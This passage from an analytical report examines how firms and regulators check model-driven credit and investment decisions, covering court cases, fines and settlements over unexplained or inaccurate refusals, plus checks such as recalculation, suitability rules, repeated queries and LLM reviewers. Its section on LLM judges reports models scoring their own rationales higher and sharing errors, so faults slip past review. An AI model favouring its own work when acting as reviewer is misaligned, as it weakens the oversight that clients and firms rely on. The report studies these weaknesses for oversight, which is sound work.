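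This suggests that firms should stop expecting one explanation to support every kind of check. A rationale with a short, linked list of the client's facts would help an adviser catch wrong inputs, which are common enough to justify the effort. Someone who can rerun the model would still need to check whether it gives those facts sensible weight.

### Clients, trained reviewers and real money

Training should help people catch bad recommendations, because someone who knows the subject can check an answer with less effort. In the exam experiment, participants who said they knew the answer correctly judged 80% of answers shown without an explanation, while those who said they couldn't solve the problem judged 47% correctly, about the same as guessing. An experienced adviser should similarly notice an absurd portfolio without an explanation. But the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's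 experiment made poor use of the advice, even though they had relevant jobs and 44% had more than five years' experience. The task may partly explain this, because knowing how to assess a mortgage is little help in guessing how much a stranger will return in a game.

None of these experiments asked trained financial advisers to review a language model's portfolio with a known fault. The loan and exam studies tested members of the public, and the professionals saw grades and symbols instead of prose. The results are therefore stronger evidence about whether clients catch bad recommendations than about whether advisers do.

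The stakes were also lower in the experiment, where a participant who wrongly accepted an exam answer lost 25 cents, whereas the client could lose years of savings. She has more reason to check carefully, and a borrower who has just lost a house because of a refusal will probably challenge it harder than someone who is imagining it. But stronger motivation doesn't give either of them a new way to check. At the French robo-adviser, where the money was real, people on phones and first-time users were more likely to accept the recommendation, while the explanation made no measurable difference. This was only a correlation, but it suggests that the circumstances in which people read advice may matter more than the reasons given for it.

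Advisers may catch a smaller share of errors in an ordinary week at a bank than the same people would in these experiments. Half of the exam answers and three of the five loan decisions were wrong, and the FCA had warned participants that the algorithm could make errors. If a bank's system makes one serious mistake in 50 portfolios, its advisers will see dozens of good ones in a row. They will also usually have other clients waiting, and Ibrahim and colleagues report that even skilled professionals accept plausible errors when they lack the time to evaluate an output properly.

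## Cases in which reasoning went unchecked or could not be explained

Nobody plants errors at a working lender as a test, so someone has to suspect an error and have the patience and legal means to pursue it. Court rulings, fines and settlements record some of the cases in which someone did. Four European disputes began when people wanted to know why a computer had refused them. Two American cases concern internal failures that no customer could have seen.

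### Who has to explain a score

A lender in Germany refused credit to a consumer based on a score from SCHUFA, a private company that rates people's creditworthiness. According to Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, judgment of 7 December 2023*, the consumer asked for the logic behind the score, and the dispute reached the courts through a challenge to a decision by the Hesse state data protection commissioner.

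The consumer relied on the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 22 restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that significantly affect a person. If a firm may make such a decision because a contract requires it or the person has consented, that person can still contest it, give their view and ask for a human to step in. Article 15 entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

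SCHUFA calculated the score, and the lender refused the loan. If only the refusal counted as a decision, the consumer could demand an explanation only from the lender, which could not give one because it had not calculated the score.

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) closed this gap in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), its first interpretation of Article 22, according to Verfassungsblog (2023). Matheson's *CJEU Delivers Important Decision on Automated Decision-making Under the GDPR* explains that a credit agency itself takes an automated decision when it produces a score on which lenders "draw strongly". The court did not order SCHUFA to explain anything. It left the German court to decide whether the score had in fact determined the refusal, whether an exception applied, and whether SCHUFA had met the conditions for lawful automated decisions, according to MediaLaws' *The Schufa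 ruling*.

A firm that has a person review the model's output before it reaches the customer can argue that a human made the decision, so Article 22 doesn't apply. After the SCHUFA ruling, that argument looks weaker if the reviewer follows the model almost every time. The court has not applied this reasoning to an adviser who approves portfolios, and the recommendation to the 61-year-old client may not count as a decision until she acts on it. But without some limit on the argument, a firm could remove a customer's right to an explanation by hiring a reviewer who approves recommendations without checking them.

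### A phone contract for ten euros a month

An Austrian mobile operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman identified in court papers as CK. It did so after an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found that she could not afford it.

CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her meaningful information about the logic behind her score. The company appealed, citing a trade secret, and in October 2019 a federal court ruled against it. Dun & Bradstreet had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", but this did not explain how it had arrived at her score.

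The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the agency had already done enough, although the agency had given CK nothing more since losing in court. CK challenged the city's decision before the Vienna administrative court, which appointed an expert to work out what the agency would have to disclose.

By then the court had seen clear signs that the agency's information was wrong. According to that information, CK had very good credit, but the profile behind the refusal rated her unable to pay €10 a month. This case comes closer than the other European cases to exposing an unfaithful justification, although the CJEU later left the Vienna court to determine whether the contradiction was real.

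The information the expert said CK needed included the data behind each factor (such as her date of birth, address and sex), the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. So that she could check this information, the agency would also have to supply the scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers. With the formula and these scores, she or her lawyer could have recomputed her score and seen whether other people's scores followed the same rule. The Vienna court thought the right to information would be useless without some such check, since any company could give false information without anyone knowing.

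### What an explanation must contain

In February 2025, the CJEU ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that a person can require the company to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, and it must let her understand which of her data the company used. The company must provide it even if its system is complicated. Handing over an algorithm or describing every step in detail is not enough, because most people could not follow either.

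The word "actually" means that the explanation must be faithful. A rationale that a bank composes afterwards because it sounds reasonable doesn't meet the requirement, however clear it is. If bank supervisors ever waived explainability for unusually accurate models, they could relax their own expectations, but not a duty that the bank owes its customers under data protection law.

For profiling like CK's, the court suggested it might be enough to tell the person how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation and has the same weakness if the company reports only one change, but the court's wording allows it to report more than one. The 61-year-old client's bank could tell her, for instance, that a thirty-year horizon would have raised her equity share from 80% to 82%, while a low tolerance for risk would have cut it to 30%.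 She would learn that her horizon hardly mattered, and anyone with access to the model could rerun it to confirm both results.

CK herself could not check the reasoning. The Vienna court had asked whether the information must be full enough for her to determine that it was accurate, and the CJEU answered by describing what the company must explain, without adopting the expert's list. It said that CK could obtain the profile used against her, and that Dun & Bradstreet would have to account for any difference between that profile and the result it had reported to her. She also has a right to check that the personal data are correct. She could therefore discover, for example, that the agency had her old address, but she would have to take its account of the procedure largely on trust.

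This outcome is defensible, because few customers could use a formula and a year of other people's scores, and those people also have privacy rights. Still, CK was relying on a company that had apparently already told her something untrue.

### Who gets to see a trade secret

Austrian law excluded access, as a rule, if it would compromise a business secret. The CJEU held that a member state can't decide this in advance. Protecting a secret doesn't justify withholding all information from the customer. A company that claims a secret must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the customer may see. The same applies if the explanation would reveal other people's data.

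The arrangement gives the formula to someone who could test it. Data protection authorities can demand all the information they need, and their staff have a duty of professional secrecy. An official with a scoring formula could recalculate CK's result and compare it with what the agency told her. The parameters of a large neural network would be much less useful, and the official would have to run the model on altered files instead.

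But the CJEU did not require anyone to make that comparison. The Vienna court had asked whether the authority or court should independently verify that the company's information was true. The CJEU's answer covers only the balancing of interests, so an official could read the formula and decide to withhold it from CK without making the comparison.

CK's case concerned a contract worth €120 a year. It took more than five years after the ruling in her favour to reach this point, and the case still had to go back to a court in Vienna.

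### Two fines over refused credit cards

Authorities can act much faster when a company gives no reasons at all. In *Computer sagt Nein* ("computer says no", May 2023), the Berlin data protection commissioner (BlnBDI) announced a €300,000 fine against a bank. A customer had applied for a credit card through an online form that asked about his income, occupation and personal details. The bank's algorithm combined his answers with data from outside sources and refused him without giving a specific reason.

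The customer had a good credit score and a high regular income, so he questioned the result. According to Alvarez & Marsal (2023), the bank replied with generic information about its scoring process. BlnBDI (2024) described this as a refusal to give understandable reasons. The customer complained, and the authority found that the bank had breached the GDPR's rules on transparency, access and safeguards for automated decisions.

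Moldova's data protection authority (NCPDP) notes in *German Federal Data Protection Authority imposes 300 000 euro fine against bank* that the algorithm applied criteria and rules the bank had defined beforehand, so the system was probably not hard to explain. Presumably the bank could have looked up which rule the customer had failed. According to the NCPDP, a bank must tell such a customer the main reasons for the refusal, with factual information about the data, the deciding factors and the criteria. In setting the fine, the German authority considered the bank's high turnover and the fact that it had designed the application process intentionally.

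*Zwischenbilanz 2025* (HmbBfDI, 2025) describes a similar case, in which the Hamburg authority fined an unnamed financial company €492,000. Several customers with good creditworthiness were automatically refused credit cards, and the company did not give them sufficient information when they asked why. The authority reduced the fine considerably because the company cooperated and worked hard to improve its process. The company accepted the penalty.

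Thomas Fuchs, the Hamburg commissioner, said that an organization whose software makes decisions about people must be able to clearly explain the main reasons for them. But neither authority reported that anyone had tested a later explanation against the algorithm, or that the refusals were wrong.

### The American duty to give specific reasons

In the US, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require a lender that refuses credit to give the applicant the specific, principal reasons in an *adverse action notice*. This duty applies whether or not a computer made the decision alone. *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* (Collazo, 2021) quotes the original reasoning for the requirement, which was that lenders who know they must explain their decisions would be less inclined to discriminate, and that refused applicants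 would learn where their credit falls short.

Lenders that use complex models may struggle to meet this duty because they may not know the principal reasons for a decision. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) acknowledged the difficulty in *Innovation spotlight providing adverse action notices when using AI/ML models*, a post it has since archived, and noted that uncertainty about the rules might be slowing lenders' use of AI. It later issued firmer guidance in two circulars. Asurity's *CFPB Circular 2022-03 Confirms Adverse Action Requirements* (2022) summarises the first, which requires lenders to give applicants accurate and specific reasons even if a "black box" made the decision.

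The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023–03* (2023) deals with the sample form in Regulation B, which has a checklist of common reasons for refusing credit, such as "unable to verify income". Many lenders had treated ticking a box as enough. The CFPB said a lender can't rely on the checklist if none of its reasons accurately and specifically describes why it refused the applicant.

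Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Calls for Increased Specificity and Accuracy on Reasons for Credit Denials* (2023) objected that the bureau's new examples were far more specific than its own form. Lenders using unconventional data therefore seemed to face a stricter standard than those using ordinary credit records. The inconsistency is real but has some justification. An applicant told that she has overdue debts can check her credit file, but if a model refused her because of where she shops, a vague phrase about her spending gives her nothing to check or correct.

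The CFPB can withdraw its circulars, so either one may no longer be in force. Withdrawal would not remove the lender's duty, which comes from the Act and Regulation B. In a 2025 case over inaccurate notices, Massachusetts cited the Act and Regulation B but did not cite the circulars.

### How a true statement becomes the wrong reason

A lender can choose a reason from the list that is true of the applicant but had little to do with the refusal. Suppose a model refuses a woman chiefly because of the college she attended. She also has fairly high debts, so the notice gives "excessive obligations in relation to income". The statement is accurate, and she will probably believe it. She may then spend two years paying off her debts and be refused again.

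A lender can mislead her without choosing badly on purpose, because "principal" has no single mathematical meaning. The official commentary on Regulation B lets lenders select reasons from a scoring system in different ways. One is to find the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below people who only just passed. Another compares her with all applicants. In this invented scorecard, more points are better:

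| Factor | Her points | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt | 30 | 45 | 48 |
| Length of credit history | 12 | 20 | 35 |

Compared with applicants who just passed, the applicant lost 15 points on debt and 8 on credit history, so debt is the main reason. Compared with all applicants, she lost 18 on debt and 23 on credit history, so credit history is the main reason. Both calculations are correct, and the commentary permits both. The choice of method matters little to her here because the notice can list both factors, but with a few hundred factors, it would determine which few she is told about.

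This is the same freedom a bank has when it picks the reference group for SHAP, except that the scorecard here is fully readable. For less readable models, lenders need both a method to find the reasons and words that an applicant can use. FinRegLab's *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models* (2026) treats these as separate tasks. A lender could identify the reasons badly and still send a well-written notice.

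### The reasons missing from the menu

Earnest, a student loan company, used models to score applicants and recommend whether to lend and at what interest rate. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office investigated the company and announced a settlement in July 2025 (*AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025). Earnest denies the allegations and settled without admitting any of them.

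Underwriters and the compliance officer were supposed to act as checks inside the company. Until 2018, underwriters could in practice overrule the models, although a written policy reserved exceptions for senior staff. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *Assurance of Discontinuance* alleges that the company had no written procedure for making these exceptions and no practice of recording them. An underwriter could offer better terms to someone with a job at a top law firm, and some applicants in similar financial circumstances got different results. The compliance officer was meant to receive written certification that each new lending criterion complied with the fair lending policy, but never received any.

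An employee who declined an application by hand had to pick one to three reasons for the notice from a drop-down menu. Earnest's models used facts about education, including the *cohort default rate*, the average rate at which a college's former students default on their loans. Some versions of the menu left out some of these facts. If the real reason was missing, the employee chose another, so the notice gave an inaccurate reason.

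Earnest also used a model to generate the reasons for declining applications automatically. It sometimes failed to produce a specific reason, and the application then went to an employee, who had to guess one "without insight as to why" the other model had declined it.

Leaving the cohort default rate out of the notice was especially bad. The Attorney General's Office alleged that using this rate penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more than white ones. If the notice had been honest, a refused applicant or her lawyer might have asked why her college counted against her. The menu therefore undermined both purposes that Collazo describes, since the applicant learned nothing useful about her credit and Earnest did not have to defend the factor.

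Under the settlement, Earnest paid $2.5 million and agreed to stop using the cohort default rate and school rank. It must test its models for unfair outcomes every year and document its lending decisions, keeping the records for four years. For adverse action notices, it must have methods for ensuring that it uses interpretable models and for checking that each reason on every notice is accurate.

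This last term goes further than anything in the four European cases because it requires a procedure for testing stated reasons as well as writing them, though Earnest can choose the method. With an interpretable scorecard, an employee could replace the factor named in the notice with a passing value and see how much the score changes. Earnest can also review its own compliance, with or without an outside firm, but the Attorney General's Office can ask for the raw data and repeat the review.

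### Changes that nobody approved

The investment manager Two Sigma trades on the recommendations of computer models. Its staff were the only people who could check those models, since clients saw little more than their returns. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) found that employees had recognised vulnerabilities in some of the models by March 2019, and that the firm waited until August 2023 to address them.

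According to the SEC, Two Sigma had no adequate written policies for dealing with the vulnerabilities and failed to supervise an employee who made unauthorised changes to more than a dozen models. As a result, the firm made investment decisions that it would not otherwise have made. It voluntarily repaid 165 million dollars to the affected funds and accounts during the investigation and agreed to pay 90 million dollars in penalties. The SEC also charged it with violating a whistleblower protection rule.

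The employee was later indicted for wire fraud, securities fraud and money laundering. According to the law firm Foley & Lardner, prosecutors allege that after his employer uncovered the scheme, he changed the models' parameters again to conceal his earlier changes.

Two Sigma's staff had the skill to find the weakness, but for more than four years nobody with enough authority got it fixed. Opaque mathematics played no part in the failure. Even a perfect explanation of the approved models would have been misleading, because the firm was running different ones. Logging every parameter change and requiring a second person to approve each one would have been more useful than SHAP, a method for explaining model outputs. The same applies to a bank whose vendor can update a language model overnight.

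### Which failures come to light

| Case | Who was meant to check | What brought the failure to light | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCHUFA | The lender and the credit agency | A refused borrower asked for the logic | The agency's score can itself count as a decision |
| Dun & Bradstreet | The agency, then the Austrian authorities | A refused phone customer complained, then went to court to have the ruling enforced | A duty to explain the procedure actually applied |
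| Berlin bank | The bank's staff, on request | A refused customer complained | A fine of €300,000 |
| Hamburg company | The company's staff, on request | Refused customers asked for reasons | A fine of €492,000 |
| Earnest | Underwriters and the compliance officer | The Attorney General's investigation | Payment, annual tests and validation of reasons |
| Two Sigma | The modellers' supervisors | Staff found weaknesses; the SEC investigated | Repayments and penalties |

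These cases can't show how often such failures happen, because nobody knows how many went undiscovered. The people who complained in Berlin and Hamburg had good credit, which gave them a reason to doubt a refusal. Someone with a middling record who gets the same unexplained letter is more likely to assume the refusal was right. Nobody in these disputes complained about a loan that a model should have refused, although a borrower who can't repay may suffer more than one who goes without a credit card.

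False reasons are harder to discover than missing ones. The German customers knew at once that they had no proper answer. The students whom Earnest declined did get answers, and investigators identified the alleged inaccuracies only when they examined how employees filled in the notices. CK was unusual because the agency's information plainly contradicted the refusal.

All six cases involve scores, rules or trading models, and there seems to be no comparable ruling yet on portfolio advice from a language model. The lack of rulings is weak evidence that such advice is sound. A client has little reason to complain until she loses money, which may take years, and even then it will be hard to tell whether the recommendation or the market caused the loss. A language model also always gives her a reason for its advice, so she won't have the cause for suspicion that led the Berlin customer to go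 to the authority.

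## Checks that do not depend on the model's own explanation

A firm can look for faults in a recommendation without relying on the model's explanation. It can change a client's age and rerun the model, as researchers have done with portfolios. It can also redo the arithmetic, apply fixed limits, compare the answer with another model's, ask the same question again or wait to see how the recommendation turns out. Most of these checks are older than language models, and each misses some kinds of error.

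### Redoing the sums

Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk caught wrong scores by recalculating them, and ordinary code can do the same for every recommendation. If a rationale states that a portfolio costs 0.4% a year, a short program can multiply each fund's fee by its share of the portfolio, add up the results and reject the rationale if the total differs.

*LLM Output Drift* (Khatchadourian and Franco, 2025) describes checks of this kind built at IBM. In one task, a model turned a plain-English question into a query on an invented database, and a program compared the resulting sum with a known total. In another, the model drafted a message to a client, and the program checked that the compliance disclaimer matched a fixed template exactly.

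The sums passed if they came within 5% of the known total, a margin the researchers took from auditing practice. That margin is too generous for personal advice, since an error of £20,000 in savings of £400,000 would pass. A matching total also doesn't prove that the query was right. If the model counts a loan repayment as groceries, total spending stays the same. Recalculation also doesn't catch a wrong fact in the client's file, such as the wrong retirement date, because the arithmetic can still be correct.

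The survey *When AIs Judge AIs* (2025) suggests that a language model with access to tools could recompute the totals in a financial text. That makes sense when the figures are scattered through several paragraphs. But the model may pick out the wrong figure, so it is safer to record the figures in a fixed form and check them with an ordinary program where the firm can.

### Fixed suitability rules

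A firm can also write some of its standards as rules that a program applies to every portfolio. One rule might allow at most 60% in equities for anyone within five years of retirement. The 80% proposed for the 61-year-old client would fail, however good the rationale was, and an adviser would have to lower the percentage or record a reason for an exception. The rule ensures that the client's time horizon is considered, even if the model ignored it.

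But someone has to choose the 60% limit, and a limit that most advisers could accept will catch only extreme portfolios. A 60% limit would allow 59% for a client who can't afford any loss and block 80% for a client whose workplace pension already covers all her bills. The firm can add conditions for such cases, but each condition requires another fact about the client, which may be missing or wrong.

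There seems to be little published evidence on how many unsuitable portfolios such rules catch. IBM's disclaimer check was much easier, because it only had to determine whether a text matched a template. A firm could test its own rules on a few hundred old files that experienced advisers had already judged.

### A simpler model, and what it costs to rely on one

A firm can compare its model with a simpler one, called a *challenger model*, and have a person review any file where the two results differ widely. For portfolios, the challenger could be as crude as the old rule of thumb that subtracts the client's age from 110 to get the percentage in equities, which gives 49% at age 61. The 31-point gap doesn't show which figure is wrong, but it marks her file for review among thousands of others.

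In lending, the same comparison shows how much predictive accuracy a bank would lose by using only the readable model, as Rudin recommends for high-stakes decisions. Lenders usually measure this accuracy by the *AUC* (area under the curve), which is the probability that the model rates a randomly chosen borrower who defaulted as riskier than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1.

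In *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations*, Kanziga, Gaba and Kanamugire (2026) compared logistic regression, the standard method behind scorecards, with XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. *A Method for Evaluating the Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (2025) made the same comparison for corporate bonds.

| What the models predicted | Logistic regression | XGBoost | Gap in points |
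|---|---|---|---|
| Credit card default in Taiwan | 0.719 | 0.775 | 5.6 |
| Ownership of a bank account in East Africa | 0.854 | 0.873 | 1.9 |
| Bond default | 0.637 | 0.991 | 35.4 |

In Taiwan, the readable model would correctly rank about six fewer of every hundred pairs of borrowers. That loss is slightly larger than usual. Kanziga and colleagues cite a 2015 comparison of 41 methods in which those that combine many models gained 3 to 5 points. The East African figures are a weaker guide to lending because they use account ownership as a stand-in for being a good borrower.

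A single decision tree scored 0.937 on the same bond data. If that tree is small enough to read, the opaque model's advantage over a readable one falls from 35 points to about 5, which weakens the case for using it. An AUC of 0.99 is also so high for a forecast of defaults that a validator should first check whether information about the defaults leaked into the inputs.

More flexible readable models may perform almost as well as complex ones. Schwartz, Wang and Fang (2025), in *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring*, trained XGBoost on LendingClub loans, used SHAP to rank its features and kept only the top ten, a cut of 88.5%. They then trained two readable models on those ten: a type of generalised additive model, and a logistic regression with extra yes-or-no features taken from tiny decision trees. Both performed about as well as XGBoost with all the features, though on only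 one data set. This is a sensible use of SHAP, because a misleading SHAP value here would make the bank's model slightly less accurate but wouldn't give an applicant a false reason.

The AUC doesn't show how much money is at stake. Schwartz and colleagues cite research from 2020 and 2021 estimating that machine learning could reduce a bank's required capital by 12.4% to 17%. However, that research compared machine learning with traditional methods, not with the newer readable ones.

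Kanziga and colleagues added an XGBoost correction to a logistic regression, aiming to combine XGBoost's performance with the regression's interpretability. The combined model performed as well as XGBoost in Taiwan. They called a prediction fully interpretable if the regression supplied at least 90% of it, and only about 6% of cases met that threshold. In East Africa, people with primary schooling or less were 32 percentage points more likely than better-educated people to receive one of the most opaque predictions, defined as those where the regression supplied less than 70%.

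This suggests that a lender would have the weakest explanations for the people with the least schooling, but the measure may exaggerate the difference. It divides the regression's estimate by the sum of that estimate and the size of the correction. With a correction of 0.05, someone whose estimate is 0.8 scores 94% and someone whose estimate is 0.1 scores 67%, so the same correction puts them in opposite groups. Kanziga and colleagues acknowledge this effect for people with high estimates, and it would also push people who are unlikely to own an account into the opaque group.

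### Asking again

Repeating a query is an easy way to check whether the answer depends on chance. Khatchadourian and Franco ran five models 480 times on tasks such as answering questions about banks' annual reports. With the randomness setting at zero, two small models gave identical answers every time, while the much larger GPT-OSS-120B's answers matched in only 12.5% of runs. They concluded that the largest models were unfit for regulated work without further validation.

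That conclusion is too broad. They tested one model of that size, with 16 runs in each condition, and counted two answers as different if even a comma changed. IBM also makes one of the two models with perfect scores. An adviser cares more about whether the equity share changes than about the wording, and Bakshi and colleagues found that repeating a prompt changed that share only slightly.

A bank may not be able to remove the variation by changing the settings. Khatchadourian and Franco describe a test by Thinking Machines Lab in which a large model gave 80 different answers to 1,000 identical requests, even with the randomness setting at zero. The answers varied with how many other requests the server was processing, which a vendor's customers don't control.

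If a model recommends anything from 40% to 80% in equities across ten runs for the same client, an adviser has good reason to reject all ten recommendations. But ten identical answers prove little, since a model that recommended 80% to everybody would also give the same answer every time.

### Waiting for the outcome

Investment returns take much longer than loan defaults to separate good recommendations from bad ones. Suppose one portfolio really does earn 2 percentage points a year more than another, and the yearly difference between them has a standard deviation of 10 points. After *n* years, the uncertainty in the average difference is

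$$\frac{10}{\sqrt{n}}$$

percentage points. It takes 100 years to bring this down to 1 point, at which the true gap is twice the uncertainty. Adding clients barely helps, because 10,000 people who hold similar portfolios in the same decade all go through the same market.

A good outcome can also hide bad reasoning. If the model recommended 80% in shares to the 61-year-old client because it misread her retirement date as twenty years away, and share prices then rose for four years, the firm would record the recommendation as a success.

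The FCA counts monitoring of live outcomes as good practice, according to Lewis Silkin. An advice firm could look for early signs of unsuitable recommendations by tracking complaints and panic selling. A client who sells everything after a 10% fall probably held more shares than suited her. But these signs appear mainly when markets fall, so an unsuitable portfolio could go unnoticed through years of rising prices.

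### Automatic halts

An automatic halt needs a measurement and a limit. For example, a firm might suspend a model if the average equity share it recommends to clients over 60 rises by more than 10 percentage points in a week. This would catch a vendor's update that caused such a jump, but not a model that had recommended too much equity from the start, because its average would show no sudden rise.

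Most public discussion of halts is still about design. According to the Bank of England's minutes of the AI consortium's June meeting, one workshop proposed four steps for handling unexpected outputs: identify the type of failure, detect it from observable signals, establish the minimum evidence needed to diagnose it, and contain it with controls chosen in advance. Another workshop warned that similar errors could build up slowly at several firms and become visible only when someone compared the firms. Such errors might never trigger a halt at any one bank. The minutes don't report any tests of these ideas.

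A halt is also of little use if the firm has nothing to switch to. The FCA expects firms to have fallback options, according to The Paypers, but Lewis Silkin reports that only a minority of firms in the UK survey had tested plans for leaving their providers. Staff may also have lost the skills to work without the model. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* (Kellogg, Ye and colleagues, 2025) discusses this problem in health care and recommends that professionals regularly do important tasks without AI. An advice firm could have its advisers build some portfolios without the model every month, which would also give it portfolios to compare with the model's.

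### A second language model as reviewer

None of these checks can test whether a written argument makes sense. A second language model can at least read the argument behind every client's recommendation. Researchers call this *LLM-as-a-judge*, and several have compared such models' judgments of financial text with people's.

In *Fund2Persona* (2026), AI judges and people preferred the same one of two pieces of personalised advice 78.7% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Only five of the 15 people worked in finance. *ICBCBench* (2026) found 72.9% agreement with experts on financial research, which it reports was higher than the agreement among the experts. But it used 36 samples and kept only those on which at least two experts strongly agreed, so it left out the difficult cases. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026) compared three models with eight experts on investment reports, and GPT-5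 came closest to the experts.

*Beyond Knowledge to Agency* (2025) reports agreement values of 0.64 to 0.84, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Three financial professionals took part. The paper describes each value as an average over pairs of experts, so the values may partly measure how well the experts agreed with each other.

Much of this evidence concerns which answer people prefer, but a firm needs to know whether the judge would detect an unsuitable portfolio. The judge and the expert can agree on which of two portfolios is better even when both are unsuitable.

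*Understanding LLM Evaluator Behavior* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study at Visa, looked more closely at judges' biases. Five models wrote rationales for how risky different types of merchant are, from grocery stores to telemarketers. The models then scored all the rationales, including their own, out of 10, and 26 payment experts scored the same texts. On average, the models gave 0.46 points more than the experts.

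Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 scored their own work 0.77 and 0.71 points higher than the other judges did. GPT-5.1 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored theirs about 0.3 points lower and were closest to the experts. Hiding the writers' names reduced these biases by only about a quarter. A bank should avoid using the same model to write and review, and should compare the reviewer's scores with those of its own experts before relying on them.

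The scoring criteria in that study were accuracy, clarity, consistency, completeness and usefulness. A rationale could score well on all five even if it had nothing to do with how the model reached its rating. *Benchmarks Are Not Validation* (2026) warns that judges may reward explanations that are plausible but wrong, and treats these judges as a supplement to fixed checks and expert review.

### When both reviewers miss the same faults

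A reviewer that reads everything has a large advantage over one that reads a sample. Suppose a firm issues 10,000 recommendations and 100 of them are unsuitable. A compliance officer who reads a random 5% will see about five of the unsuitable ones. If she spots 60% of those, she catches about three.

| Who reviews the 10,000 recommendations | Unsuitable ones caught | Unsuitable ones that reach clients |
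|---|---|---|
| A person reads a random 5% | 3 | 97 |
| A person reads all of them | 60 | 40 |
| A person and a model read all, and their misses are independent | 92 | 8 |
| A person and a model read all, and the model misses half of what the person misses | 80 | 20 |

Of the 100 unsuitable recommendations, the person who reads everything misses 40. If the model misses 20% of faults, independently of which ones the person misses, it misses 8 of those 40, so 8% of the unsuitable recommendations get past both. If the model's 20 misses all fall among those 40, 20% get past both. A vendor could truthfully advertise an 80% detection rate in either case, because the model misses 20 of the 100 each time.

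There is good evidence that language models share errors, which matters when one model reviews advice written by another. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. In a larger set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

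Models from the same company shared more errors, so a reviewer from a different vendor should help a little. But more accurate models also shared more errors, even across companies. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it overrated the weaker ones because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given the same answer. A firm that tests its reviewer only on faults that people invented may therefore overestimate how well the reviewer catches another language model's faults.

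Adding more models doesn't solve this. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but the vote didn't always select it. These were legal questions, but there is no obvious reason to expect better results on pension questions.

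Even a different kind of model may not provide an independent check. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested specialised judging models and found that they made errors in the same places as language models. One possible cause is similar training. Another is disagreement among the human raters, in which case some of the shared "errors" may not be errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) proposes giving less weight to agreement between judges whose errors are correlated, but no fixed rule for combining the judges worked best for every pattern of shared errors.

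A firm can measure how often the model misses the same errors as the firm's advisers by collecting unsuitable recommendations that the advisers approved and checking how many the model flags.

A judge model can also screen everything first and leave people to review the cases it flags, as Kellogg and colleagues suggest for hospitals. In the invented example, if the model flags 80 of the 100 unsuitable recommendations and wrongly flags 5% of the 9,900 suitable ones, the compliance officer would read 575 files instead of 500. If she still spots 60% of the faults in the files she reads, she catches 48 instead of 3.

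This is a much better use of her time. She should still read some files that the model didn't flag, because otherwise the firm will never learn about the other 20. A random sample of 500 unflagged files would contain only about one of the 20, so she would need a much larger sample to estimate how many the model misses.

### Outside testers and the vendor's model

A firm that designs its own tests may choose ones its system is likely to pass. Some regulators now support testing with outside help. In the FCA's AI Live Testing scheme, firms test AI applications with support from the regulator and from Advai, a London company that specialises in testing AI. The FCA (2026) chose eight firms for the second round, including Barclays, Experian and UBS. Their projects include supporting investment decisions and giving consumers insights into their credit scores. Retail Banker International (2026)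 reports that the tests involve real customers in a controlled setting.

The FCA plans to publish an evaluation in the first quarter of 2027, so there is no public evidence yet on how many faults the scheme finds. The firms in the scheme applied to take part, and a firm with a poorly tested system has less reason to apply.

The FCA's announcements don't specify what access Advai gets to a vendor's model. If a bank can only send prompts and receive answers, its testers can probably do no more than that. They could repeat queries, recalculate figures or change a client's age, but they couldn't trace how the model reached an answer or confirm that the vendor hadn't changed the model since the last test.

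The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) has mostly made firms responsible for getting what they need from vendors. It reviewed major banks' use of AI in 2024 and used the findings in guidelines it proposed the next year, according to *Monetary Authority Of Singapore Guidelines For Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Management* (2025). It issued the final version on 7 October 2026. Lianhe Zaobao's *金管局发布AI风险管理指引 机构用第三方AI须担主责* (2026) reports that firms must obtain sufficient assurance from vendors and add controls where that assurance falls short. If the risk is still too high, they should consider limiting, suspending or replacing the vendor's system. The expectations on testing and vendors apply from October 2028, according to The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* (2026).

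Neither newspaper mentions any right for the firm or MAS to inspect a vendor's model. A large bank may be able to negotiate access, but a small insurer probably can't, and a replacement from another vendor may be just as hard to inspect.

Supervisors can still learn a lot from how a system behaves. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues report that the Swiss regulator, FINMA, looked more deeply at AI applications whose decisions firms had to justify to clients, investors or others, to understand what drove the results or how the application behaved under different conditions. A supervisor can also compare firms that use the same model. In the UK survey, three companies accounted for 54% of firms' connections to vendors' models, so a fault that testers find at one bank may well affect clients at several others.
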